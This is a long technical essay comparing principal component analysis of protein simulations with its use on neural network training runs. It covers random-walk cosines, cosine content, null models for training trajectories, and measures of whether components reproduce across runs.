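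Their method instead cuts a long simulation into separate chunks and treats these as repeated experiments. For each chunk, it finds the 50 others with the most similar value of a component $Y$ at the start and checks how similar they still are after a delay $\tau$. This gives a number $\Delta$, close to 0 if the starting value predicts the later one well and close to 1 if it is no help. The method then repeats the calculation with a second component $X$ included in the comparison, multiplied by whatever factor $\alpha$ works best. If $\Delta_Y$ is the result without $X$ and $\Delta_{XY}$ the best result with it, the relative improvement, called the imbalance gain, is

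$$1 - \frac{\Delta_{XY}}{\Delta_Y} .$$

In ubiquitin, the first component helped predict the second and third much more than they helped predict it. Its influence was weaker on the fourth, barely visible on the fifth, and close to zero on later components. In NTL9, the first component helped predict all four of the others that the team examined in detail. It was also much slower, with a memory of about 1 microsecond compared with about 200 nanoseconds for the rest. The second through fifth components predicted each other about equally well.

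The fading signal in ubiquitin fits the 1993 picture, in which the large motions affect one another and the small ones are nearly independent. It is also consistent with the failed simulations, because the study tests components in pairs, and hundreds of narrow components could still act together on a large motion, as they would if the rest of the protein had to adjust at every new well. Banerjee and colleagues caution that a positive gain does not prove a causal link, since a third variable may drive both components, although a gain of zero does rule one out.

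In a single training run the dependence can be total. The two scores in the five-checkpoint example have zero correlation, but they satisfy

$$p_2 = \sqrt{2} - \frac{p_1^2}{2\sqrt{2}}$$

exactly, so the first score determines the second. The same holds whenever the first score only ever rises. Each of its values then occurs once, which identifies the checkpoint and with it every other score. This is true of any one-way path and reveals nothing about whether learning along one component affects learning along another.

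Cutting the run into chunks would not help either, since each chunk starts at a different stage of training. A researcher would need many runs with different random seeds to test, for example, whether networks that are ahead on component 1 at step 10,000 tend to be ahead on component 2 at step 20,000. Such a pattern could still have a shared cause, such as favourable starting weights that speed up progress along both components. Training allows a more direct experiment, in which the researcher copies a checkpoint, changes the copy's weights to shift its outputs along one component, and continues both runs on the same examples.

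## Random walks that look like collective motion

In the five-checkpoint example, the second score is an exact function of the first, so plotting one against the other gives an arch. A path with no preferred direction can produce almost the same arch. Hess (2000), in *Similarities between principal components of protein dynamics and random diffusion*, noted that the leading scores of large simulated proteins often resemble cosines. Hess derived the principal components of a high-dimensional random walk and found that its leading scores are almost perfect cosines. A smooth leading component can therefore look like a slow collective motion of the protein even if the simulation was too short to show anything except diffusion.

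### Why diffusion produces cosines

A random walk adds an independent random step at each time:

$$x_t = x_{t-1} + \xi_t .$$

The steps have a mean of zero. Suppose the units are such that their average squared length is 1. In a space with many more dimensions than the walk has steps, two random steps are almost always nearly perpendicular, so their inner product is close to 0, while the inner product of a step with itself is close to 1. The position at time $s$ is the sum of the first $s$ steps. The inner product of two positions therefore counts the steps they have in common:

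$$x_s \cdot x_t \approx \min(s,t) .$$

The randomness has disappeared from this formula. Two walks go off in different directions, but their tables of inner products are nearly identical.

This table is all that principal component analysis needs to find the scores. After centring, the $n \times n$ table of inner products between states has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the covariance matrix, up to a constant factor, and its eigenvectors are the component scores over time, up to scale. Let $\varphi(t)$ be one of these eigenvectors. Its mean is zero because the states are centred. For a long walk, an integral can replace the sum over states:

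$$\int_0^n \min(s,t)\,\varphi(s)\,ds = \lambda\,\varphi(t) + c ,$$

where $c$ is the constant that centring removes. Differentiating with respect to $t$ once, and then again, gives

$$\int_t^n \varphi(s)\,ds = \lambda\,\varphi'(t), \qquad -\varphi(t) = \lambda\,\varphi''(t) .$$

Only sines and cosines satisfy the second equation, and the first determines which ones. At $t = n$ the integral is empty, so the slope of $\varphi$ is zero at the end of the walk. At $t = 0$ the integral covers the whole walk and equals zero, because $\varphi$ has a mean of zero, so the slope is zero at the start as well. This leaves

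$$\varphi_k(t) = \cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right), \qquad \lambda_k = \frac{n^2}{\pi^2 k^2}, \qquad k = 1, 2, 3, \dots$$

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein use matrices instead of integrals. Their eigenvalue is $1/\big(2[1-\cos(\pi k/n)]\big)$, which is practically the same number when $k$ is much smaller than $n$. Since the sum of $1/k^2$ over all $k$ is $\pi^2/6$, component $k$ explains a share of

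$$\frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

of the variance, or 61%, 15% and 7% for the first three. Twelve components are enough for about 95% and 66 for about 99%, however many thousands of dimensions the walk has.

Over the whole walk, the first score completes half a cycle (from one extreme to the other), the second completes one cycle, and the third completes one and a half. Plotting any two of them against each other gives a Lissajous curve, the path of a point that oscillates at one frequency horizontally and another vertically. For the first two scores the curve is a parabola, because $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$. Its turning point comes exactly halfway through the walk, although nothing special happens then.

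Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein checked the prediction with 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the observed scores differed from the cosines by less than the thickness of the plotted lines. The steps don't have to be Gaussian or equally large in all directions, provided the noise is spread over many more directions than there are steps. Fewer directions are enough for a rough resemblance to the cosines. A blog post, *the purposeful drunkard* (Vaintrob, 2025), plots walks in different numbers of dimensions, and the walk looks random in five dimensions but forms a clean arch in 500.

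A cosine also changes slowly near its extremes, so the states concentrate there. The top and bottom 5% of the range together contain 29% of the states. A histogram of the first score therefore has two peaks, as if the protein had two stable shapes. Unfinished diffusion could produce the non-Gaussian distributions of the 1993 lysozyme study. Hayward, Kitao and colleagues attributed clusters in the plane of the first two components to local energy minima, but a random walk on a flat energy surface can also form clusters.

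### Cosine content in protein simulations

The cosine content measures how closely a score $p_k$ follows the cosine that diffusion would produce:

$$c_k = \frac{2}{n}\,\frac{\left(\int_0^n \cos(\pi k t/n)\; p_k(t)\,dt\right)^2}{\int_0^n p_k(t)^2\,dt} .$$

It is 1 for a perfect cosine with the expected number of swings and 0 for a score that has no correlation with it.

In *Convergence of sampling in protein simulations* (2002), Hess presented the cosine content as an indicator of bad sampling. A value near 1 suggests that the simulation was too short, but a low value does not guarantee good sampling. A protein that jumps to a new shape early in a simulation and never returns also gives a low value.

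A simple model shows why the cosine content should fall as a simulation gets longer. Suppose that every step also pulls the walker back towards the centre by a fraction $\alpha$ of its distance:

$$x_t = (1-\alpha)\,x_{t-1} + \xi_t .$$

This is a random walk inside a parabolic energy well. If it starts at the centre, the pull is negligible at first, so the walk looks free for roughly $1/(\alpha(2-\alpha))$ steps, which is 500 steps for $\alpha = 0.001$. In the 1,000-step examples of Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, the curves for $\alpha = 0.0001$ were almost identical to those of a free walk. They began to deviate visibly at $\alpha = 0.001$, and at $\alpha = 0.1$ the cosine pattern was unrecognisable. The cosine content of a protein simulation therefore depends on its length relative to the time the protein takes to return to the centre.

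Longer simulations do not always solve the problem. In *Time-lagged Independent Component Analysis of Random Walks and Protein Dynamics*, Schultze and Grubmüller (2021) examined a related method that looks for the slowest directions instead of the widest. It keeps the directions along which the position at one time correlates most strongly with the position a fixed delay later. Random walks produced cosine-like curves with this method too, though the curves changed abruptly at certain delays. They then analysed 1-microsecond simulations of two proteins, using 90,000 frames of each. The results were very similar to those of random walks, especially for the larger protein. Even a microsecond can be too short, because the slowest motions are also the furthest from equilibrium. How long a simulation needs to be therefore depends on the protein and the motions being studied.

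Some protein researchers objected that cosines do not make a simulation worthless. In *Random Matrix Theory in molecular dynamics analysis*, Palese (2015) ran short simulations, designed to have a high cosine content, of apoCox17, a protein that carries copper in mitochondria. Random matrix theory predicts the range of eigenvalues a correlation matrix would have by chance alone, so eigenvalues outside that range suggest real structure. Palese found such structure and concluded that the protein's motion was "not really Brownian", even though its leading scores looked like cosines.

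The meaning of this result depends on how chance is defined. The standard form of the theory assumes independent frames, so a random walk would also fail the test, because each position is close to the one before. The test would then show only that the frames are not independent noise, which is a weaker conclusion than that the protein is not diffusing. But a protein's bonds and close packing can make it diffuse much more easily in some directions than in others, so those directions can contain information about its structure even when the scores look like cosines.

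De Groot's group makes a similar distinction in its course material at the Max Planck Institute for Biophysical Chemistry. Students first see cosines in a simulation of argon gas, whose atoms have no bonds, and then in a protein. According to the course, a high cosine content shows that the motion has not converged, but the direction of the component may still be meaningful. To find out, one has to compare the components from different parts of the trajectory. For example, a protein may have opened its cleft only part of the way, so that the variance gives the wrong extent for the motion but the direction is roughly right.

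### Directed change also produces cosines

For a training run there is a more basic difficulty. Suppose that a network moves in a straight line at a steady speed. After centring, its only score is $p(t) = t - n/2$. With the length of the run set to 1, the two integrals in the cosine content are

$$\int_0^1 \cos(\pi t)\left(t-\tfrac12\right)dt = -\frac{2}{\pi^2}, \qquad \int_0^1 \left(t-\tfrac12\right)^2 dt = \frac{1}{12},$$

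so the cosine content is

$$2 \cdot \frac{4}{\pi^4} \cdot 12 = \frac{96}{\pi^4} \approx 0.986 .$$

A perfectly directed path thus has almost as high a cosine content as perfect diffusion, and a steady bend does little to lower it. If the analyst saved checkpoints very densely along the path of the five-checkpoint example, which has no randomness, the first score would have a cosine content of $96/\pi^4$, and the second, which is a parabola in time, would have $90/\pi^4$, or about 0.92.

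Other kinds of directed movement have lower values, depending mainly on when the movement happens:

| Movement along a single direction | Cosine content |
|---|---|
| Steady throughout the run | 0.99 |
| Exponential approach that closes 95% of the gap | 0.85 |
| One jump, halfway through | 0.81 |
| Exponential approach that closes over 99.9% of the gap | 0.41 |
| One jump, after a tenth of the run | 0.22 |

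Protein researchers can use a high cosine content as a warning because a protein in equilibrium should show no overall drift. If its score goes from one extreme to the other and stops, the simulation needs to run longer, whether the cause is diffusion or a slow drift towards equilibrium. Training is supposed to move a network away from its starting point, so a run that is working as intended may produce the same value.

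Neuroscientists have had similar trouble with recordings of brain activity. In *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*, Shinn (2023) showed that data that change smoothly over time can produce oscillating components without containing any oscillation. Much as with random walks, if neighbouring states resemble each other and the resemblance fades with the time between them, the table of inner products has a smooth, regular pattern, and its eigenvectors are sine-like waves. In *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, a commentary on Shinn's paper, Dyer and Kording (2023) warn that very different datasets can therefore have similar components, which makes it hard to attribute a specific meaning or origin to any of them.

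Small differences in timing are enough to cause the effect. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (2016) gives the example of many neurons that all respond with the same bell-shaped signal $z(t)$, each with its own strength $a_i$ and a small time shift $\tau_i$. Then

$$a_i\, z(t+\tau_i) \approx a_i\, z(t) + a_i \tau_i\, z'(t) .$$

Without the shifts, one component would describe all the neurons. With them, a second component appears, whose score follows the slope of the signal.

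The same could happen in a network if many outputs rose along one S-shaped curve with slightly different delays. The first score would follow the rise, and the second would follow its slope, which is greatest in the middle of the rise. Plotting one against the other would give an arch whose top marks the moment of fastest learning. This turning point would be informative even though the second component reflects only differences in timing.

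### Comparing training runs with random walks

Researchers plotted training runs in this way before they knew what a random walk would look like. According to the blog post *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped*, the 2016 workshop paper *Visualizing Deep Network Training Trajectories* applied principal component analysis to saved weights and found oscillations and Lissajous curves that were hard to explain. Vaintrob describes making a similar mistake with a colleague. They plotted the output of a program that samples a network's weights at random and saw curved paths. They decided that the sampler must be drifting in some hidden direction, although all their other measurements indicated that it was unbiased. Vaintrob tried the same plot on a random walk only later.

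Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared random walks with the weights of two models during training. One was a linear model trained for 10,000 steps to classify small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection. The other was ResNet-50, an image-recognition network with about 25 million weights, trained for 150,000 steps on the much larger ImageNet collection. They saved the weights at every step during the first, middle and last 1,500 steps, and every 100 steps over the whole run. ResNet-50 has too many weights to analyze directly, so they projected them onto 30,000 random directions, which roughly preserves the distances between checkpoints.

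At first, the linear model had more variance in its leading components than a random walk has, which indicates directed movement. By the middle of training, its variances were flatter, apart from the first, and looked more like those of a walk in a parabolic well. ResNet-50 stayed closer to a free random walk. Its curves from the middle of training were almost identical to Lissajous curves, except that the ends of the parabola turned slightly outwards. Its first component also had more variance than in a random walk, particularly at the end of training. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein concluded that the distribution resembles that of a random walk with a large drift, meaning a constant push in one direction.

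ResNet-50 learned to recognise photographs with 71% accuracy even though its weights moved like a random walk. The comparison with a random walk gives every direction in weight space equal importance, but millions of weights can wander without affecting the outputs much, while the useful changes make up a small part of the variance. Analysing outputs, as Hoogland and colleagues did, removes movement that does not change the outputs for the chosen inputs, but it does not remove all randomness. If the outputs change roughly in proportion to the weights, a random walk in the weights causes one in the outputs, which will again show cosines if enough output directions take part.

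Hoogland and colleagues acknowledged this problem in an appendix on the pitfalls of their method. They wrote that Lissajous curves should be the null hypothesis for a training run, the result to expect if nothing interesting happened, so a turning point alone is not good evidence of an important event. They plotted the first four scores of both transformers over time, next to those of a random walk with 5,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. Many of the transformers' scores resembled cosines only during parts of training. The team also warned against dismissing a whole plot because part of it looks like a Lissajous curve, since one stage of training can dominate the plot and hide the others.

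The appendix compares the shapes of the curves. The following table adds the shares of variance, with the theoretical values for a random walk in the first row:

| | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk in many dimensions | 61% | 15% | 7% | 83% |
| Language transformer | 56% | 15% | 7% | 78% |
| Regression transformer | 65% | 8% | 5% | 78% |

The language transformer is very close to a random walk. If 8% of the variance were unrelated jitter, spread thinly over many other components, the first three components of a random walk would explain 56%, 14% and 6% of the variance. But in the regression transformer, the second component explains only about half as much as it would in a random walk.

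The match does not prove that the language transformer moved at random. Shuffling the checkpoints would leave all three numbers unchanged, although the shuffled sequence would no longer resemble a random walk. A network could also follow a smooth, deterministic curve with exactly these variances. The table does rule out a common argument for structure. Explaining 78% of the variance in 10,000 dimensions with three components does not show that training follows a simple low-dimensional path, because three components explain 83% for a random walk with no structure.

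The forms that Hoogland and colleagues looked for also need to be compared with a random walk. The top of a random walk's arch is a vertex whose circle is centred on the mean, as in the five-checkpoint example. But in the plot of components 1 and 3, the random walk has an inflection point at that moment, where the curve is locally straight and no circle fits. Requiring all three plots to agree therefore correctly rules out this point.

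The paper's more general definition of a form lacks this protection. It requires a point $Q$ in the three-dimensional space for which the first three derivatives of the squared distance from the path are zero. This gives three linear equations for the three coordinates of $Q$, which have a solution at almost every moment of any smooth three-dimensional path, including the smoothed path of a random walk. A distance that stays flat for a while is therefore weak evidence by itself, because some point nearly always produces it.

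### Better null models for training

A free random walk with constant steps describes any training run poorly. A more useful null model would keep the run's known features, such as its learning rate and checkpoint times, and leave out only the structure being tested.

Drift is the most obvious addition. If each step includes a constant push of length $v$ as well as noise with an average squared length of 1, the push accounts for a share of about

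$$\frac{v^2 n}{v^2 n + 2}$$

of the total variance after $n$ steps. A push only a tenth as long as the typical noise already accounts for half the variance after 200 steps and 96% after 5,000. Noise partly cancels itself out, while a steady push accumulates.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein note that when a long random walk has a constant drift, the first component picks out the drift and the others behave like a random walk without it. This needs a small correction, because a single run has only one net displacement and the analysis cannot separate the drift from the distance that the noise happened to cover. The first component absorbs both, along with the half-swing cosine of the random walk. The second component then has 38% of the remaining variance and the third has 19%. The corresponding figures are 34% and 16% in the language transformer, and 23% and 14% in the regression transformer.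 A random walk with drift therefore matches the variances of the language transformer fairly well and those of the regression transformer less well.

The learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, usually falls during training. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein trained a linear model on artificial data and found that its step size decreased exponentially. A random walk whose steps shrank at the same rate produced curves that looked very similar to the model's. The curves of ResNet-50 and the CIFAR-10 model over their whole runs also resembled those of a walk with shrinking steps. Momentum, which carries part of each update into the next, has a smaller effect. It shifts variance towards the leading components in short runs, but in the limit of a very long run each component's share of the variance is the same as without momentum.

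Uneven checkpoints have an effect much like that of changing step sizes, because the analysis only sees how far the network moved between one checkpoint and the next. The derivation for a plain random walk can be extended to both cases:

| Random walk | Shares of components 1 to 3 | Second score turns after |
|---|---|---|
| Constant steps, even checkpoints | 61%, 15%, 7% | 50% of the run |
| Step size falls tenfold (exponentially), even checkpoints | 63%, 15%, 6% | 26% of the run |
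| Constant steps, logarithmic checkpoints from step 1 to 100,000 | 66%, 14%, 6% | 22% of the run |

The shares barely change, but the turning point comes much earlier. With logarithmic checkpoints, diffusion causes a turn at step 22,000 of a 100,000-step run, instead of at step 50,000 as in the textbook result. A researcher who knew only the textbook result might mistake the earlier turn for a real event.

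Some features of the curves survive all these changes. For a walk without drift, let $\Phi(t)$ be the integral of a score from time $t$ to the end of the run. If the variance of the steps at time $t$ is $g(t)$, the earlier derivation becomes

$$\Phi''(t) = -\frac{g(t)}{\lambda}\,\Phi(t), \qquad \Phi(0) = \Phi(n) = 0,$$

which is the equation of a vibrating string whose weight is unevenly distributed along its length. The score turns wherever $\Phi$ is zero, and these places correspond to the points where the string stays still. However uneven the string, its first mode has no such points between the ends, its second has one, and its third has two, one on each side of the second mode's. So in an ideal random walk of this kind, the first score never turns back, and the second turns exactly once, between the two turns of the third.

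The 2024 transformers do not fit this pattern well. Hoogland and colleagues list comparisons in which the language transformer's second and third scores were both near a turning point at step 7,000. The regression transformer's first score was near one at steps 34,500 and 168,900, although it should have none in a driftless walk. These turning points are better evidence against pure diffusion than an arch is for learning. They are not conclusive, because "near" is imprecise, smoothing can shift a turning point, and a rapid early phase moves a random walk's turns closer together.

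A simulated null model can account for all of this. One way to build it is to calculate the change in the output vector between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints, reverse the sign of a randomly chosen half of these changes, and add all the changes up to make an artificial run. Each change keeps its size and its place in the schedule, so the effects of the learning rate and the checkpoint spacing remain, but any consistent direction disappears. Repeating this a thousand times shows how often chance alone produces an arch as wide, or a turn as sharp, as the one in the real run.

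A comment under Vaintrob's post suggests a permutation test instead: shuffle the data to destroy its correlations, then compare the eigenvalues before and after. If this means shuffling the states, the test is far too easy to pass. Shuffling removes the resemblance between neighbouring states of a random walk, so even a pure random walk would appear to have highly significant structure. Reversing the changes avoids this mistake because the artificial runs are also random walks.

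Reversing signs has its own weakness, because it also destroys the correlation that momentum creates between successive changes. The momentum setting for ResNet-50 was 0.9842, so each update influences about the next 60 steps. If the checkpoints are closer together than that, the researcher should reverse whole blocks of neighbouring changes instead of single ones. Even then, a clear difference between a run and all its artificial versions shows only that the run has a direction. Almost any successful training run will pass that test, so a claim about a particular stage needs a stricter null model that keeps the run's overall drift, to test whether the turn at that stage is still unusual.

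## Whether the same components appear in a longer or repeated run

To find out whether a repeated protein simulation or training run has the same leading principal components, we have to start by comparing the components' directions. Similar score curves are no evidence that two runs have anything in common, because two independent random walks in many dimensions have nearly identical component scores even though their principal components are almost perpendicular.

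In 1996, protein researchers argued about whether the same components appear in a longer or repeated run. They disagreed partly about whether each component has to recur or only the essential subspace.

### Comparing directions, subspaces and variances

The simplest test takes one component from each run and calculates their inner product, which is 1 or −1 if they lie on the same line and 0 if they are perpendicular. This test is too strict when two components have similar variances. Suppose an object slides on a floor, with a variance of 5 from east to west and 4 from north to south. In a second run, the variances happen to be 4 and 5. The first component has changed from east–west to north–south, so the inner product of the two first components is 0, even though the object covers the same floor in both runs.

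Such swaps are common because sampling error mixes components of similar variance. With $n$ independent frames from a Gaussian distribution, the typical angle by which components $i$ and $j$ turn towards each other is, in radians,

$$\frac{\sqrt{\lambda_i \lambda_j}}{|\lambda_i - \lambda_j|\,\sqrt{n}} .$$

With 100 frames, this is about 26 degrees for variances of 5 and 4, and less than one degree for variances of 5 and 0.1. Sampling error therefore mixes the leading components with each other much more than with the narrow ones. Neighbouring frames of a simulation are not independent, so $n$ is much smaller than the number of saved frames.

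The root mean square inner product, or RMSIP, ignores rotations inside the subspace. For the $q$ leading components $u_i$ of one run and $v_j$ of another, it is

$$\mathrm{RMSIP} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q}\sum_{j=1}^{q} (u_i \cdot v_j)^2} .$$

The root mean square inner product (RMSIP) of two sets of components is 1 if the sets span the same space and 0 if the spaces are perpendicular. Two random sets of $q$ components in $d$ dimensions give about $\sqrt{q/d}$. A protein of 56 amino acids has 168 alpha-carbon coordinates, so the chance value for ten components is $\sqrt{10/168} \approx 0.24$. Pontiggia, Colombo and colleagues obtained the same figure numerically, with a spread of 0.02, in *Anharmonicity and self-similarity of the free energy landscape of protein G*. Some papers leave out the square root, which turns an RMSIP of 0.7 into an overlap of 0.49.

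The RMSIP depends on the cutoff $q$. In the floor example it is 1 for two components but 0 for one, because the cutoff then falls between two nearly equal variances. It also ignores how far the system moved. Hess's 2002 paper on sampling proposed a measure that avoids both problems by comparing the whole covariance matrices $A$ and $B$:

$$\Omega = 1 - \left[\frac{\sum_i (\lambda_i^A + \lambda_i^B) - 2\sum_{i,j}\sqrt{\lambda_i^A \lambda_j^B}\,(u_i \cdot v_j)^2}{\sum_i (\lambda_i^A + \lambda_i^B)}\right]^{1/2} .$$

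This covariance overlap is 1 for identical matrices and 0 when the two runs move in perpendicular spaces. Each pair of directions counts in proportion to its variances, so a swap between nearly equal components costs little. The following table compares three possible second runs with a first run that has variances of 5 (east–west), 4 (north–south) and 0 (up–down):

| Second run | Inner product of first components | RMSIP of two components | Covariance overlap |
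|---|---|---|---|
| Variances of 4 east–west and 5 north–south | 0 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Same directions, but twice as far in each | 1 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Variances of 5 east–west and 4 up–down | 1 | 0.71 | 0.33 |

### The dispute over short simulations

In *Principal component analysis and long time protein dynamics*, Balsera, Wriggers and colleagues (1996) argued that simulations of the time were too short for principal component analysis to find a protein's slow motions. They supported this with simulations of G-actin, the single-molecule form of a protein that assembles into filaments in cells, and with a mathematical model. The analysis would recover this model exactly given unlimited data, so its failure on a short run must come from the limited sampling.

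Balsera and colleagues compared the two halves of the 470-picosecond run of G-actin, a protein with 375 amino acids. The variances along the largest components converged slowly, and the components from the two halves had little overlap. The inner products between all pairs of components showed little tendency to be larger for pairs of similar rank.

The group behind essential dynamics replied the same year in *The Consistency of Large Concerted Motions in Proteins in Molecular Dynamics Simulations* (de Groot, van Aalten and colleagues, 1996). They ran 13 simulations of the B1 domain of protein G, which has 56 amino acids. Seven runs used the same settings and differed only in the atoms' initial velocities. Four others each changed one setting, such as the temperature or the treatment of bonds, and two had no water. Most runs lasted 300 picoseconds, of which the team analysed the last 250,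 and one of the first seven continued to 1 nanosecond.

The ten leading components had an average squared overlap of 0.49 between the six short runs with identical settings, compared with 0.06 expected by chance. The four runs with a changed setting had overlaps of 0.47 to 0.52 with the same references, so these changes made no more difference than new initial velocities did. The individual components varied from run to run. De Groot and colleagues concluded that the subspace is reproducible, but that a few hundred picoseconds is too short to determine the directions within it.

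An overlap of 0.49 leaves half of the squared length outside the other run's subspace, which may not sound like agreement. De Groot and colleagues pointed out that both sets contain noise, so each should be closer to the fully converged subspace than to the other. A rough calculation supports them. They found that the mismatch fell mainly on components 11 to 50. If the errors of two runs are independent and spread evenly over those 40 directions, and each run has a squared overlap $s$ with a common subspace, their overlap with each other is

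$$s^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}(1-s)^2 .$$

Setting this to 0.49 gives an $s$ of about 0.7. But the common subspace need not be the one that an infinitely long simulation would find. All the runs started from the same crystal structure and ended soon afterwards, so they may share features of the conformations near it. Also, if the common subspace were the converged one, the 1-nanosecond run should have been closer to it, and so to the short runs. Its overlap with them was 0.53, within the spread of the other comparisons.

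The total fluctuation was less consistent. It ranged from 0.24 to 0.39 square nanometres in the six short reference runs and was 0.53 in the longer run. The squared overlap does not measure such differences, and it can also miss changes in the components' rank. One of the runs without water had an overlap of 0.48, practically the same as the reference runs. De Groot and colleagues therefore added a penalty for when a high-ranking component of one run resembles a low-ranking component of another. The penalty was 1.52 for the run without water, compared with 1.16 for the reference runs.

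The two groups disagreed less about the facts than their conclusions suggest. Both saw single components change between short samples. They studied proteins of very different sizes, and larger proteins generally have slower collective motions. De Groot and colleagues' data show that a small protein's essential subspace is far from random after 250 picoseconds, but a sample that short could not establish that the same subspace describes motion over much longer times.

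### Tests on hundreds of nanoseconds

Ten years later, Lange and Grubmüller (2006), in *Can Principal Components Yield a Dimension Reduced Description of Protein Dynamics*, had simulations long enough to test this. One covered 450 nanoseconds of crambin, with 46 amino acids, and the other 200 nanoseconds of T4 lysozyme, with 164. They cut short fragments from various points in each trajectory, found the components of each fragment, and asked how much of the whole trajectory those components could describe. If $P$ projects onto the fragment's leading components and $x$ is a frame's displacement from the mean, their measure is

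$$\gamma = \left\langle \frac{\lVert P x \rVert^2}{\lVert x \rVert^2} \right\rangle ,$$

with the average taken over all frames of the long trajectory. Unlike the RMSIP, $\gamma$ gives more weight to the directions in which the protein really moves far.

For crambin, 14 of the 138 alpha-carbon components from a 1-nanosecond fragment described 67% of the displacement over 450 nanoseconds. Fourteen random directions would describe about 10%. The 67% was 86% of the maximum possible with 14 components, which the components of the full trajectory reach. For T4 lysozyme, 30 of 492 components from a 5-nanosecond fragment described about 84% of the motion over 200 nanoseconds.

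The lysozyme trajectory visited three conformations for more than 50 nanoseconds each, and a 5-nanosecond fragment usually covered only one of them. The movements within one conformation thus contained much of the information about the transitions to the others. Lange and Grubmüller also tested the fragments against 38 crystal structures of T4 lysozyme, which include open and closed forms and are independent of the simulation. The agreement improved with fragment length at a similar rate.

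In the same test on a random walk of 200,000 steps in 200 dimensions, a fragment had to include more than half the walk before its components described the whole well. This comparison rules out the possibility that the protein diffuses equally freely in every direction. A protein needs a stricter comparison, however, because a molecule diffusing at random within the limits set by its bonds and packing would also keep returning to the same subspace.

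Pontiggia and colleagues analyzed four 100-nanosecond simulations of protein G and found a likely reason why the components are stable. They grouped frames with similar shapes into clusters. The ten leading components were similar across clusters, and they also described most of the displacement between the clusters' typical structures. A protein fluctuating in one energy minimum therefore moves along roughly the same directions that lead to the next. The ten leading components from the first nanosecond were also consistent with those from intervals of up to 90 nanoseconds, including intervals from the other runs.

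The amplitudes did not settle as the directions did. Along the slowest direction, the distribution had a single peak after 1 nanosecond but several after 5 to 10, as the protein reached new energy minima. The rank correlation between corresponding entries in the covariance matrices of whole trajectories was only about 0.15. Pontiggia and colleagues concluded that one can determine the directions of slow motion with much more confidence than the amplitudes.

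Lange and Grubmüller's explanation starts instead from the components with little motion, which resemble the near-constraints described in 1993. Even a short run samples these fast, small motions well enough to determine their subspace, and therefore the essential subspace orthogonal to it.

Single components still changed considerably from one window to another in the new simulations. Over 500 picoseconds, the tables of inner products looked much like those of Balsera and colleagues, and the clear concentration near the diagonal appeared only with windows of 5 nanoseconds or more. The stable subspaces were also larger than the two or three components that people usually plot. With only five components from a short simulation, the best approximation to a T4 lysozyme structure could be off by 4 ångströms, or 0.4 nanometres. Getting the error below 1 ångström took about 30 components from a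 5-nanosecond fragment.

The choice of atoms partly determines whether the leading components are slow, as Balsera's argument required. When computed from alpha carbons alone, the first component of crambin contained fast vibrations with almost the same weight as slow motion, but it contained only slow motion when computed from all non-hydrogen atoms. Lange and Grubmüller suggest that leaving out atoms cuts off part of each fast collective vibration, and that the remainder mixes into the slow components. An alpha-carbon analysis can therefore find a reproducible subspace without separating slow motion from fast.

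In practice, people judging a short trajectory don't have the long one to compare it with. Lange and Grubmüller instead used a neighbouring fragment of equal length, testing how well the components from one half of a run describe the other half. Across all their tests, the result predicted agreement with the full trajectory with a correlation of 0.98 and a typical error of 0.04.

### What can replace a longer simulation in training

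This test fails for a training run. In the five-checkpoint example, the leading component is almost purely output B for the first three checkpoints and almost purely output A for the last three. The inner product of these two components is about 0.04. They differ because output B changed before output A, and the path contains no randomness, but a protein researcher would conclude that the run was far too short.

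Training for longer doesn't test whether the same components reappear, because the network moves on to a new state instead of returning to the old ones. The closest substitute for a longer simulation is another run with a new random seed, the number that determines a run's random choices. A seed can set the starting weights, the order of the training examples, or both. A researcher can change one of these at a time to find out which of them the components depend on.

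Seeds bring in a kind of variation that equilibrium simulations do not have, because runs can make the same changes at different times. Suppose two networks both jump a distance $L$ along direction A and later the same distance along a perpendicular direction B. The first makes its jumps after 10% and 50% of the run, and the second after 50% and 90%. Their covariance matrices are

$$L^2\begin{pmatrix} 0.09 & 0.05 \\ 0.05 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad L^2\begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0.05 \\ 0.05 & 0.09 \end{pmatrix} .$$

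The first component lies 16 degrees from B in one run and 16 degrees from A in the other, so the inner product of the two first components is only 0.53. The RMSIP of the first two components is 1, which means both runs span the same two-dimensional subspace. Saving more checkpoints would not remove the difference between the first components, since neither contains any sampling error. A researcher who compares seeds should therefore compare subspaces first, and then look at when each run moves within them.

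The chance value is a poor standard for networks because almost any two networks trained on the same task will exceed it. With 8,192 outputs, two random pairs of components have an RMSIP of about 0.02. Two runs could start with the same outputs and end with the correct answers, but take completely unrelated detours on the way. Each path would lie in a plane that contains the line from start to finish, so the RMSIP of two components would be 0.71. Removing the start-to-finish direction from every output vector before fitting the components shows whether the detours are similar. In this example, the RMSIP then falls to 0.

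A second set of inputs tests whether the components depend on the examples chosen. Components based on different inputs cannot be compared with an inner product, because their entries refer to different outputs, but their scores at the same checkpoints can be compared. Carroll and colleagues did something similar when they varied the number of test sequences, although each smaller set was part of the next larger one. The resemblance between the curves for 16 and 512 sequences owes little to this overlap, because the 16 make up only 3% of the 512. The resemblance does not show that another training run would produce the same curves.

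Saving checkpoints more often tests whether gaps in the record cause errors. In *Mode Dynamics*, components computed from the same run overlapped less as the spacing between checkpoints grew, so a difference between two seeds means little unless both runs use the same checkpoint schedule. Agreement between the odd and even checkpoints of a single run is weak evidence, because neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same network.

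### Repeated runs so far

Hoogland and colleagues trained each of their two transformers five times, with different starting weights and orders of examples. All five language models went through the first four stages of training, and in three of them the last stage divided further. All five regression models went through the same five stages with very little variation. This is good evidence that the order of the stages is repeatable in these two settings, but it comes from the local learning coefficient, not from principal components.

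The first version of the study reported that the stage boundaries of the regression models moved slightly between runs while their order stayed the same. Unlike the later version, it states that the models shared their initial weights, which would make its test weaker than the later one. Hoogland and colleagues also printed the essential dynamics of only one regression seed and referred readers to an online repository for the other runs. The paper therefore gives no evidence that the regression model's four forms have counterparts in a second run.

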